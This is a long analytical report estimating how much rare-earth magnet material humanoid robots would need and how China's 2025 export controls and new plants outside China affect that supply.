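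An estimate for industrial robots also suggests that analysts' figures run high. The price-reporting firm SMM, in *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*, puts these robots' magnet use at 16,783 tonnes in 2025. Spread over the 570,000 robotic arms that Denain and Rivière counted, that is 29 kg per arm, or nearly 5 kg for each motor in a typical six-jointed arm. An electric car's drive motor is far more powerful, yet it needs only 2 to 4 kg, according to the IEA. SMM may be counting other machines as well.

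A reasonable central estimate for a full-size humanoid is therefore 2 to 3 kg, with 4.5 kg as a cautious upper limit.

### World magnet output against the three test rates

Estimates of world output differ by almost a factor of two. *Global Rare Earth Magnets Market*, a market-research report, puts demand for rare-earth magnets at close to 385,000 tonnes in 2025. SMM's *Rising Costs& Decline in Demand,NdFeB Production Declined in August* reports that China alone made 29,599 tonnes of sintered NdFeB in August 2025, equivalent to 355,000 tonnes a year. However, SMM is probably counting blocks before machining, which turns part of each block into scrap.

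Raw material use suggests a lower total. According to S&P Global, about 97 percent of NdPr goes into magnets. The 108,000 tonnes of oxide used in 2025 would be enough for about 320,000 tonnes of magnets containing 28 percent NdPr. But much of the recycled supply is reused factory scrap. If all the recycled supply is scrap of this kind, finished magnets would total only about 210,000 tonnes. The table uses a round figure of 300,000 tonnes. If the 210,000-tonne estimate is right, every share in the table should be about 1.4 times as large.

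| Robots a year | At 2 kg each | At 3 kg each | At 4.5 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000 t (0.7%) | 3,000 t (1%) | 4,500 t (1.5%) |
| 12 million | 24,000 t (8%) | 36,000 t (12%) | 54,000 t (18%) |
| 1 billion | 2 million t (7×) | 3 million t (10×) | 4.5 million t (15×) |

A million robots a year would hardly affect the market. S&P Global expects demand for NdPr to grow by 32 percent between 2025 and 2030 anyway, which means roughly another 100,000 tonnes of magnets.

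At twelve million a year, humanoids would be one of the larger uses of rare-earth magnets. For comparison, Alden estimates that the drive motors of all the electric cars sold in 2025 contained about 30,000 tonnes of magnets. Other estimates for electric cars are much higher, apparently because they include the small magnets in steering, pumps and speakers. SMM projected 75,000 tonnes for China's electric cars alone in *NdFeB Production May Increase Slightly in 2025 with Rising Demand*, and S&P Global's estimate of a 25 percent share for electric and hybrid vehicles works out to about 80,000 tonnes worldwide.

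Wind turbines use 10 percent of NdPr by the same count, or a little over 30,000 tonnes of magnets. That estimate seems high, because SMM's figure for China in 2024 is only 9,735 tonnes and China builds most of the world's turbines. Even if the estimate is right, 12 million robots with 3 kg of magnets each would use at least as much as the wind industry.

Suppliers would need to provide only part of the 36,000 tonnes in the first year. On the path to 12 million robots a year described earlier, factories build about 2.9 million during 2028. Those robots would contain 8,700 tonnes of magnets, about 3 percent of a year's output.

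But a billion robots a year, even at 2 kg of magnets each, would need about seven times the world's current total magnet output. At 3 kg each, output would have to grow tenfold, which would take about 40 years at the 6 percent annual growth that S&P Global projects. Mines and refineries would have to grow too, because no stage of the supply chain has that much spare capacity.

### Dysprosium and terbium

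The world sold only about 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium and 800 tonnes of terbium in 2024, according to IEA figures that Alden cites. One gram of terbium gives a magnet as much heat resistance as 2.5 grams of dysprosium, so the combined supply is equivalent to

$$2{,}700 + 2.5 \times 800 = 4{,}700\text{ tonnes of dysprosium}$$

How much dysprosium a robot needs depends on how hot its magnets get. Robot makers don't publish their magnet grades, so Alden inferred them from Kollmorgen's joint motors, whose coils can reach 155 °C. Magnets run cooler than coils, which suggests a mix of grades H and SH. According to a US Department of Energy table, a kilogram of grade H contains 28 grams of dysprosium, and a kilogram of grade SH contains 42 grams.

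Makers can often halve that with grain-boundary diffusion. They coat the finished magnet with dysprosium and heat it, so the metal seeps in along the boundaries between grains, where demagnetisation tends to start. Alden assumes robot magnets use this method, which brings the average down to 17.5 grams per kilogram.

Electric-car magnets run hotter, so even after such savings they contain 4.25 to 5.5 percent heavy rare earths, almost three times as much per kilogram. The table shows what robots with 3 kg of magnets would need under each assumption, as a share of the 2024 supply.

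| Robots a year | Grades H and SH, with diffusion (53 g per robot) | Grades H and SH, without diffusion (105 g) | Electric-car grades (146 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 12 million | 13% | 27% | 37% |
| 1 billion | 11× | 22× | 31× |

On Alden's assumptions, the supply of heavy rare earths would be about as tight as the supply of magnets. Heavy rare earths would run short before magnets do only if robots need grades that withstand higher temperatures. With 4.5 kg of car-grade magnets per robot, 12 million robots a year would take 56 percent of the heavy rare earth supply, and electric cars already take 31 percent.

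Nobody outside the robot companies knows which column is closest. Grade H may be enough for a robot that carries light boxes around a warehouse, but may not be for a construction robot that lifts all day in the sun, and the robots in *AI 2027* do a lot of building. Designers have some room to use less heat-resistant grades if they add cooling, thicken the magnets or limit how long a joint can hold its peak torque, but these changes make the robot heavier or less capable.

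The supply of heavy rare earths is also harder to expand. They are by-products of a few deposits, and over 40 percent of the dysprosium and terbium mined in 2024 came from Myanmar, where the IEA describes the industry as largely informal. China refines most of the supply and has required export licences since April 2025, so a buyer elsewhere can run out even when global supply is plentiful.

### Forecasts of a shortage, and the robot numbers behind them

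Many published warnings about magnets assume far more robots than *AI 2027* does. For example, S&P Global (2026) quoted Ryan Castilloux, the head of Adamas Intelligence, as saying that meeting Elon Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids by 2040 would take more than 100 times current world production of NdFeB magnets.

That multiple appears to cover the entire fleet. Ten billion robots at 3 kg each contain 30 million tonnes of magnets, or 100 years of output at 300,000 tonnes a year. If factories built the fleet over ten years, at a billion robots a year, annual magnet output would have to be about ten times what it is now, which is still a large increase. Crosscurrents28 reports an even higher multiple, 186, for what it calls an optimistic scenario, and treats it as the increase needed in annual output, which appears to confuse the fleet's total demand with yearly demand.

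The commodity consultancy CRU expects growth to come later. In *The next commodity battleground*, Nikolic estimates how many jobs robots could fill in each country and how soon, then adds replacements for robots that wear out after about seven years. In the middle scenario, the world makes 100 million humanoids a year in 2040 and 400 million in 2050.

Nikolic estimates that each robot contains 1 to 2 kg of rare earths. That would mean 3.5 to 7 kg of magnets, which is more than most other estimates, so the 1 to 2 kg may be the weight of the whole magnets. If it is the weight of the rare earths alone, robots in 2040 would need 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of rare earths a year, compared with about 90,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in all of today's products. CRU already projected a shortage of rare earths without robots, as the title of its *Robots can widen the projected rare earth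 supply deficit* (2026) indicates.

Morgan Stanley's analysts have modelled the shortage, but accounts of their result conflict. Market Index, an Australian investment site, reports that humanoids would leave NdPr supply 13 percent short in 2040 and 26 percent short in 2050. In the bank's own podcast, *Humanoids’ Insatiable Hunger for Minerals*, an analyst puts the 2040 shortfall at 26 percent. A market can usually close a gap of either size over 15 years, through new mines, higher prices and motors that use less magnet material.

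Forecasts of magnet demand from humanoids are modest for the next few years. Market participants told Argus they expect 890,000 humanoids in 2030, which would need 1,800 to 3,600 tonnes of magnets at 2 to 4 kg each. Adamas Intelligence thinks programmes already announced could use nearly 1,000 tonnes a year by 2028, enough for about 300,000 robots.

The study in *Chem Circularity* reaches a similar conclusion using a more careful method. It estimated the quantities of 18 critical materials in the motors, batteries, electronics and frames of four kinds of machine: small drones, large drones, humanoids and four-legged robots. Magnets posed the greatest risk. According to Nandi, a million humanoids a year would need about 1,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium, which is consistent with 3.5 kg of magnets per robot. The 1,000 tonnes equals 20 percent of current US use but only about 1 percent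 of world use. The study concluded that the risks are largely manageable.

Robot makers can also tolerate higher magnet prices than other buyers can. The *Global Rare Earth Magnets Market* report values the market at about $19 billion, or roughly $50 per kilogram, so the 3 kg of magnets in a robot cost about $150. That is under 1 percent of the cost of building a humanoid, not the 15 to 20 percent that Crosscurrents28 gives. If magnets became ten times as expensive, a robot would cost about $1,350 more to build, a small increase for a machine that can replace a worker.

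Makers of washing machines and air conditioners would be much more sensitive to such a price. Household appliances, electronics and other small-motor products take 47 percent of the world's NdPr, according to S&P Global, and many of them could use weaker magnets. That comes to more than 150,000 tonnes of magnets a year, about three times what 12 million robots would need at 4.5 kg each. Robot makers could get most of what they need by outbidding these buyers, provided that magnet makers, nearly all of which are in China, are allowed to sell to robot makers.

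## How much of the supply does China control, and what did its 2025 export restrictions do?

Chinese factories made 94 percent of the world's sintered rare-earth magnets in 2024, up from about half in 2005, according to the IEA. China's share of other actuator parts is much smaller. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* breaks down the world's capacity for four of them:

| Part | China | Japan | Other leading country | Rest of the world |
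|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 90% | 3% | US, 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | Germany, 20% | 15% |
| Encoders | 40% | 30% | Germany, 15% | 15% |
| Drive electronics | 30% | 20% | South Korea, 15% | 35% |

Gearbox production is split more evenly. Based on the makers' sales, Chinese companies produced about half of the 2.7 million strain wave gears sold in 2025, and Harmonic Drive in Japan produced most of the rest. China depends on other countries for most of its roller screws and many of its grinding machines.

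China's share of the magnet supply chain is lowest in mining. It mines about 69 percent of all rare earths, according to McKinsey, and 60 percent of those used in magnets, according to the IEA. It refines 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, which gives it control over other countries' ore too. Most of Myanmar's dysprosium and terbium, for example, has to go through a Chinese refinery before it can be used in a magnet.

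### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's second-generation Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. Magnets account for almost none of the $85,000 difference, since 3 kg of them cost only about $150. Most of it probably comes from actuators and other precision parts that companies outside China make in small numbers.

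That is a big handicap for a company selling robots today, but it would matter less if robots could do most manual work. A robot that worked around the clock for three years, as in Todd's estimate, would cost about $5 an hour in parts instead of $1.75. That is still far below a US factory wage, and the extra cost would probably shrink as suppliers outside China made more parts.

Magnets, by contrast, are cheap, but a buyer outside China may be unable to get them at any price, because Chinese sellers need their government's permission to export many of them.

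### The April 2025 licences

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its customs agency imposed the requirement in *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which took effect the day they issued it.

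An NdFeB magnet needs an export licence only if it contains terbium or dysprosium, because neodymium and praseodymium aren't on the list. The rule covers the heat-resistant grades that robot joints under heavy load would probably use, but not the ordinary grades used in headphones. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets, which withstand more heat than NdFeB, so a motor maker can't avoid the licence by switching to them.

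The controls also delayed many magnets they did not cover. All rare-earth magnets share one customs code, as SMM's *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in May 2025* (2025) explains, so customs officers cannot tell from the code whether a shipment contains dysprosium. The announcement requires exporters to declare whether their goods are controlled, and customs holds any doubtful shipment until the doubt is resolved. In June 2025, customs was delaying low-performance magnets for appliances and consumer electronics, according to Invezz's *China's rare earth magnet exports tumble amid new restrictions and classification chaos* (2025).

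Electronic components and products made from controlled magnets are exempt from China's export licence requirement, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the rules. This exemption probably covers complete motors and actuators. If so, an American robot maker that can't get magnets for its own motors can still buy finished actuators or whole robots from China. The restrictions would then put more pressure on foreign companies that make their own motors, as Tesla does, than on those that buy them from China.

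China said it required export licences for national security and non-proliferation reasons. Many others saw the licences as retaliation for American trade measures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets plummet in May* (2025). Both could be true, because these magnets are used in missiles and fighter jets.

### How far exports fell

China exported a little over 5,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in March 2025. Exports halved in April and more than halved again in May, to 1,238 tonnes, the lowest monthly total since February 2020, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online. That was 74 percent less than in May 2024.

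The fall was specific to magnets and similar products. China's total rare earth exports rose 23 percent between April and May, to the highest monthly figure in a year, according to The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025). The new rules did not cover most of that tonnage.

Part of the collapse in exports came from applications waiting for a decision. Chinese regulations give MOFCOM up to 45 working days to decide on an application for a dual-use export licence (one for goods with both civilian and military uses). If an exporter applied in the first week of the restrictions, MOFCOM had until about the second week of June to decide. Low exports in April and May therefore don't show that it was refusing most applications. But manufacturers complained that it approved licences sporadically, so a company couldn't plan around a fixed delay. After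 talks with the United States in London in June, MOFCOM announced that it had approved "a certain number" of applications, without saying how many.

Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. The Standard reported that several European car-parts plants stopped production in early June, and according to the IEA, some carmakers had to slow or halt their own lines. Ford, for example, closed its Chicago assembly plant for about a week in May. Few companies held large stocks of magnets, which were cheap and had always been easy to buy.

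Prices rose much more outside China than inside it. In Europe, rare earths cost up to six times as much as in China, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). This is a serious problem for European magnet makers, whose Chinese rivals still pay the lower price. It matters much less to robot makers, because on Alden's assumptions a robot contains 53 grams of dysprosium, which would cost only $53 even at $1,000 a kilogram.

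### The effect on Optimus

On Tesla's earnings call on April 22, 2025, Elon Musk said that the magnet controls had affected Optimus, a problem McKinsey also mentions. He explained that the motors in the robot's arms have to be small, so Tesla designed them around permanent magnets. Tesla was seeking a licence, and China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use.

Tesla has not published how many robots it failed to build as a result. The delay was evidently temporary, because Tesla was making several hundred robots a week by August 2026.

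Tesla needed few magnets for Optimus. At 500 robots a week and 3.5 kg of magnets per robot, it would need about 7.6 tonnes a month, or 1.5 percent of US magnet imports from China in August 2026. In April 2025 it was building far fewer robots than that. Tesla was held up by the wait for a permit rather than by a physical shortage of magnets.

### The October 2025 measures

China expanded the controls in six notices in October 2025. They would have reached much further into the robot supply chain than the April licences did:

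| Notice | What it covers | Why it matters for robots |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Synthetic diamond powder, diamond wire saws and grinding wheels | Factories use diamond tools to cut magnet blocks |
| 56 | Equipment and chemicals for processing rare earths | New refineries and magnet plants elsewhere need them |
| 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | Some magnets contain holmium |
| 58 | Certain lithium batteries, battery materials and the equipment to make them | Robots run on lithium-ion cells |
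| 61 | Foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths or depend on Chinese technology | Motors and magnets made outside China could need a Chinese permit |
| 62 | Rare-earth technology, including designs and repair work | Foreign plants could lose access to Chinese know-how |

Notice 57 would still have left neodymium and praseodymium uncontrolled, along with cerium, lanthanum and promethium, which is radioactive and hardly occurs in nature.

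Notice 56 may have been the most damaging to anyone trying to make magnets outside China. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025) specifies the controlled equipment in detail, including separation tanks with mixing chambers of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres. Pillsbury's summary also lists furnaces, presses, diffusion equipment and several separation solvents. A company building a refinery with 1,000 linked tanks could have needed licences for both the tanks and the solvents in them.

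Notice 61, the broadest, would have required foreign exporters to get a Chinese permit for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value, according to CSET's English translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Goods made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology would also have needed a permit, whatever the share. The listed goods included parts and assemblies containing magnets with dysprosium or terbium.

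Almost any heat-resistant magnet made with Chinese dysprosium would exceed the 0.1 percent threshold. A kilogram of magnets costs about $50, so the threshold is 5 cents. On Alden's assumptions, that kilogram contains 17.5 grams of dysprosium, worth $1.75 even at $100 a kilogram. A Japanese company selling such a magnet to an American robot maker would therefore have needed permission from Beijing.

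A complete actuator comes closer to the threshold. One with 85 grams of magnets contains about 1.5 grams of dysprosium. If the actuator costs $1,000, that dysprosium would have to be worth $1 to reach the threshold, or about $670 a kilogram. Dysprosium has usually cost much less than that in China, but some European buyers paid more in 2025. Whether the actuator needed a permit might therefore have depended on which price officials used.

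MOFCOM would in principle have refused permits for foreign military users, companies on its control and watch lists, and companies owned 50 percent or more by those listed companies. It would have decided case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. The part of notice 61 covering Chinese-made goods took effect at once, but the rules on foreign-made goods were not due to start until December 1, 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

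MOFCOM described the scope as limited and promised easier licensing, in answers published in SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls* (2025). However, Enlit World reports that the IEA estimated full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the goods that depend on these materials, so it is better read as a measure of exposure than as a forecast of losses.

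### The pause, and what it leaves in force

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, China suspended all six notices from November 7, 2025 to November 10, 2026, but it did not suspend the April licences.

On November 9, 2026, the day before the pause was due to end, MOFCOM extended it to January 10, 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The extension covers the same six notices, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026).

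The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to maintain the truce that expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they reached no new agreement on rare earths. The April licensing system was still in force at the start of December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

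Separately, China imposed controls on the United States in 2024. It banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users and largely stopped sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to any American buyer. It has paused the restrictions on those three metals until January 27, 2027, but the military ban remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

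Two-month extensions make it hard to plan a factory, because a company that orders Chinese furnaces for a magnet plant outside China cannot know whether they will need a licence by the time they are ready to ship.

### Who can buy magnets in 2026

China's total rare-earth magnet exports have more than recovered, reaching record amounts in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*). Hsiao reports that magnets flow freely to most countries, but that China limits supplies to the United States and has restricted exports to Japan since January.

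Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reported that exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 20 percent less than in July and 13 percent less than a year earlier. Monthly exports can change for ordinary commercial reasons, so the drop is weak evidence that China was deliberately applying pressure.

The evidence for Japan is stronger. Magnet exports to Japan fell by 52.2 percent in July and 17.1 percent in August compared with a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). In August, exports of rare-earth compounds to Japan fell by 48 percent and those of unwrought tungsten by 94.7 percent. A general shortage wouldn't explain these declines, because China's total magnet exports were at record levels.

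Japan's position matters to robot makers elsewhere because Japan supplies many of their encoders and strain wave gears. Strain wave gears contain no magnets, but the motors that drive them do, so a Japanese company that sells complete actuators could lose orders if it couldn't get magnets.

### Enough magnets in the world, but not for every buyer

China's magnet exports recovered quickly after May 2025, once the government issued more licences. This shows that the problem was access to magnets, since China's factories could still make them. A shortage of precision gearboxes would take much longer to fix.

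The number of robots a country can build depends heavily on which magnet supplies it has access to. The table uses the earlier estimates of 300,000 tonnes of world output and 3 kg per robot, and assumes that all of the available supply goes to robot makers.

| Supply | Magnets a year | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 300,000 t | 100 million |
| All countries except China (6 to 10 percent) | 18,000–30,000 t | 6–10 million |
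| US imports from China at the August 2026 rate | 6,100 t | 2 million |

The middle row is too optimistic for a real embargo, because car plants, wind-turbine makers and armed forces would compete for the same magnets. Many magnet makers outside China buy their refined rare earths from China, so if China also withheld dysprosium and terbium, they might have to produce weaker grades or cut production until they found another supplier.

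### A scale-up led by China

China already makes enough magnets to equip 12 million humanoids a year, so its robot makers would not have to wait for a new mine or magnet plant. The robots would need 36,000 tonnes of magnets, about 13 percent of China's output. China exports roughly 58,000 tonnes in a normal year, judging by the monthly rate in May 2024, so it could meet this demand by keeping about 60 percent of its exports at home, though foreign carmakers would suffer.

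Chinese companies also start with more production. Suppose the world makes 200,000 humanoids a year when demand jumps, and companies outside China make a fifth of them. To reach a million a year, Chinese companies would need to double their production 2.6 times, compared with 4.6 times for companies elsewhere.

China's weak points are grinding machines and robot computers. Japan, Germany and Switzerland could restrict exports of the grinding machines that Chinese screw and gear makers need. Most humanoid makers also use off-the-shelf computers, most prominently Nvidia's Jetson modules, according to McKinsey. The United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, as BigGo Finance reported, and could extend them to robot computers. Chinese firms might replace the computers sooner than the grinding machines, because a robot can work with a less efficient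 chip but not with badly ground roller screws.

### A scale-up led by the United States

An American programme to build one million humanoids a year would need 3,000 tonnes of magnets, about half of what the country now imports from China. That is possible if relations stay good and robot makers outbid other buyers. Building 12 million a year would take six times the current imports, and China would have to agree to supply them.

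Beijing would have strong reasons to refuse magnet exports. It already wanted assurances that the magnets for Optimus would not be put to military use when the robot was barely in production, and it bans dual-use exports to American military users. In *AI 2027*, China and the United States are rivals and some of the robots are weapons, so a company would struggle to show that its magnets were only for civilian use.

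Even if MOFCOM cooperated, export licensing could be too slow. Reaching 12 million robots a year within twelve months requires output to double every two months, which is about as long as MOFCOM may take to decide on one application. Robot makers would have to apply for far more magnets than they needed at the time, and might appear to be hoarding.

American companies could instead import finished Chinese actuators under the exemption for electronic products. This would ease the shortages of magnets and gearboxes and keep costs down. But the companies would depend on China for about half the value of each robot, and MOFCOM could end the exemption by issuing another notice.

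A stockpile would be cheap by comparison. The 2.9 million robots built while production rises to 12 million a year would need 8,700 tonnes of magnets, which would cost about $435 million at current prices. Manufacturers could buy uncut blocks to avoid guessing the shape of future motors. Getting the magnets out of China would be difficult, because 8,700 tonnes equals 17 months of American imports at the August 2026 rate, and carmakers and other manufacturers already use those imports.

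## How soon could other countries replace Chinese magnets, or robots do without them?

A stockpile would have to last until factories outside China could take over. Those factories will probably make about 35,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets in 2028 and 50,000 tonnes in 2030, up from 18,000 to 30,000 tonnes now. Robot makers could probably get enough for a million humanoids a year, but 12 million would need slightly more than those factories' entire 2028 output. Motors without rare earths already drive some cars, but in a robot's leg they would be much heavier than motors with NdFeB magnets.

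### Plants that are running or under construction

Two companies produce most of the separated rare earths outside China. Lynas mines ore in Western Australia and separates most of it in Malaysia. MP Materials mines and separates rare earths at Mountain Pass, California, and makes magnets in Texas.

| Plant | Product | Tonnes a year | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | NdPr oxide | 7,260 in the year to June 2026 | Running at about 70% of capacity |
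| MP Materials, California | NdPr oxide | About 4,000 at the latest rate | Running; output rose 41% in a year |
| Iluka, Australia | Light and heavy oxides | 17,500 of all rare earths | 65% complete; start has slipped from 2025 to 2027 |
| MP Materials, Independence, Texas | Magnets | 3,000 after expansion | First sales due in late 2026, about a year after first magnets |
| MP Materials, 10X, Texas | Magnets | About 7,000 | Due in late 2028, on schedule |
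| Neo, Estonia | Magnets | 2,000 at first | Opened in September 2025 |
| JS Link, South Korea | Magnets | 1,000 | Has a long-term supply deal with Lynas |
| JS Link, Malaysia | Magnets | 3,000 | Agreement with Lynas dates from July 2026 |

The Lynas total is the sum of four quarters in Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Quartr's *Lynas Rare Earths (LYC) Q3 2026 earnings summary* gives 8,000 tonnes a year as 75 percent of capacity, which implies a full capacity of about 10,600 tonnes. MP Materials made 1,018 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Griffin's *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026).

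Together the two companies now make about 11,300 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year. At roughly 1 kg of oxide per robot, that would be enough for about 11 million robots, not counting losses. The shortage outside China is therefore mostly further down the supply chain, in heavy rare earths and magnet factories. The IEA expects this imbalance to last. For 2035, it counts over 50,000 tonnes of planned mine output outside China (measured as magnet metals), under 40,000 tonnes of refining and about 18,000 tonnes of metal, alloy and magnet production.

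Japan has the longest-established magnet industry outside China, with makers such as Shin-Etsu and Proterial. McKinsey puts Japan's share at 3 percent, which works out to about 9,000 tonnes a year. It gives the United States the same share, which looks too high because the country's best-funded magnet maker has barely begun to sell. The US figure may include capacity that isn't yet in use.

Lynas also wants to set up a magnet-processing plant in the United States and is looking for more ore from other companies' mines, according to *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals* (Smith, 2026).

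### Heavy rare earths are scarcer

Lynas became the first heavy rare earth producer outside China when it produced its first dysprosium in May 2025, according to Argus Media (2025). Over the next four full quarters, it produced 9, 26, 8 and 19 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides. The total of 62 tonnes is under 2 percent of the roughly 3,500 tonnes of the two metals sold worldwide in 2024.

Those 62 tonnes of oxide contain about 54 tonnes of metal. That would be enough for about a million humanoids a year if each used 53 grams, as Alden assumes, and car makers got none. If the robots used electric-car grades of magnet, it would be enough for only 370,000.

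Lynas is expanding its heavy rare earth plant in Malaysia, but the estimated cost has risen from A$180 million to A$294 million. The company blames extra equipment to meet customers' purity requirements, the higher price of equipment made outside China, and geopolitics. It plans to add one element at a time. Samarium came first, in March 2026, slightly earlier than Lynas Rare Earths (2026) had forecast in January. Gadolinium should follow in the second half of 2027 and yttrium in early 2028, but none of the three replaces dysprosium in an NdFeB magnet.

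MP Materials has roughly kept to its schedule for producing heavy rare earths. In November 2025, it aimed to start testing its heavy rare earth plant in mid-2026, ahead of regular production. By November 2026, the plant's first circuits were running, and the company expected to produce dysprosium and terbium at commercial scale before the end of the year. It plans to use most of this output in its own magnets, including those for electric cars, so robot makers would get these metals mainly by buying MP's magnets.

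Iluka has also reported its first commercial-scale dysprosium and terbium, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026), although its refinery is only about two-thirds built. In France, Carester raised money in March 2025 for a plant designed to make about 600 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides a year, nearly ten times what Lynas makes now. Carester planned to open the plant at the end of 2026.

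If Iluka and Carester come close to meeting their plans, heavy rare earth supply outside China could reach several hundred tonnes a year by 2028 or 2029. On Alden's assumptions, 100 tonnes of oxide would be enough for about 1.6 million robots. But new separation plants rarely reach full output in their first year, and most of the plants' customers will be carmakers.

*US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* reports a more optimistic projection from a Reuters analysis of IEA data. By 2030, the United States would meet about 95 percent of its own demand for magnet rare earths, while China would still supply 60 percent of the world's. The projection assumes that every project opens on time. It also adds four metals together, so plentiful neodymium could hide a shortage of dysprosium, and the analysis projects that China will still dominate heavy rare earths.

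### Why the plants take years

A mining company first needs permits, which often take years. It also has to work out how to concentrate its ore, because each deposit contains a different mix of minerals. Problems continue after a mine opens. In the second quarter of 2026, a change in the ore at Lynas's mine and a new crusher left more impurities in the concentrate, which reduced output at two processing plants, one of them in Malaysia.

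A separation plant is slow to start and easy to disrupt, because a change in one of its linked tanks spreads to the others. MP's chief operating officer, Michael Rosenthal, warned investors in November that the effects of minor disruptions can last several weeks.

Equipment is another cause of delay. Few companies outside China make the stainless steel cells for separation, the electrolysis cells that turn oxide into metal, or the casters and presses for magnets. Delivery can take several years, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. New producers also lack unpublished practical knowledge, such as how to adjust a furnace when a batch of powder is slightly too coarse. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* estimates that mineral refineries cost 20 to over 150 percent more to build outside the leading countries than inside them, and 50 percent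 more to operate.

An experienced magnet maker can build a factory fairly quickly. Neo, a Canadian company that already made magnetic materials in China, took a little over two years to build its Estonian plant. MP Materials, which had never made magnets, broke ground on its Independence plant in 2022 and is making its first sales more than four years later.

The step from first magnets to first sales accounts for about a year of that time. In November 2025, MP Materials promised "first commercial output from Independence by year-end", according to TipRanks' *MP Materials reports Q3 adjusted EPS 10c, consensus 16c*. It made its first magnets on commercial equipment that quarter, but General Motors then had to qualify them, and the first shipments were not due until the last quarter of 2026. Sales will stay modest until the second half of 2027, because customers are using up older stocks and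 introducing the magnets one product and one factory at a time.

A robot maker could probably move faster than General Motors, since it has fewer existing models and changes its designs more often, but it would still need magnets from a working factory. MP had broken ground on its 10X factory by early May 2026 (MP Materials, 2026) and plans to commission it in late 2028, about two and a half years later. At that pace, a similar factory started after a jump in demand at the end of 2027 would produce its first magnets in mid-2030. Any qualification would come after that.

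### What public support has achieved

Investors in rare earths worry about a price collapse as well as high costs. Molycorp, the previous owner of the Mountain Pass mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. Lenders to a new plant know that Chinese producers can undercut it for years.

The US Defense Department dealt with this risk in a July 2025 agreement with MP Materials. The department guarantees the company $110 per kilogram of NdPr for ten years. When the market price is lower, it pays the difference, whether MP sells the material or stockpiles it. The department also bought $400 million of preferred stock in the company.

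The government paid MP Materials $51 million under the guarantee in the last quarter of 2025 (MP Materials, 2026). Payments should be much smaller now that the market price is close to the floor. For the last quarter of 2026, the company expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes at around $100 per kilogram and to receive about $8 million from the government, or about $8 per kilogram.

MP doubled its NdPr output to 2,599 tonnes in 2025, but the price floor took effect only that October, so most of the increase came from earlier investment. The clearest results of the agreement are the 10X factory, which also has $200 million in incentives from Texas, and the end of MP's sales to China, where it had shipped rare earth concentrate for refining until July 2025.

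Price floors are an expensive way to attract investors. For a typical rare earth refinery outside China, the IEA estimates that price support adds 2.4 percentage points to the rate of return and costs the government $18 million a year. An upfront grant adds 1.3 points for $3.5 million a year, about a third of the cost per point. But a grant doesn't protect the plant if prices collapse after it opens, the risk that worries lenders most.

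Japan and Australia have supported particular companies for longer. Japan's government helped finance Lynas after China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, and Lynas recently signed an updated 12-year supply agreement with its Japanese backers. The Australian government is lending Iluka up to A$1.65 billion for its refinery.

The EU has relied more on targets. Its Critical Raw Materials Act aims for no single outside country to supply more than 65 percent of the EU's consumption of any strategic material by 2030. It also limits permit decisions for selected projects to 27 months for mines and 15 months for processing plants. From 2028, industrial robots and other listed products with more than 0.2 kg of magnets will need a label, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. The article adds that Europe has almost no refining capacity to meet the target.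 Neo's factory, which received an EU grant, is the main new source of magnets.

Robot makers could easily absorb the extra cost of non-Chinese supply. The IEA estimates that rare earths make up about 40 percent of a magnet's cost. At that share, tripling their price would add only about $120 to the cost of a robot.

### How many robots could these magnets equip?

Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook Top Predictions for 2026* (2026) counted nearly 80,000 tonnes a year of magnet capacity outside China, either running or planned for 2030. The firm expected planned capacity to approach or pass 100,000 tonnes a year during 2026.

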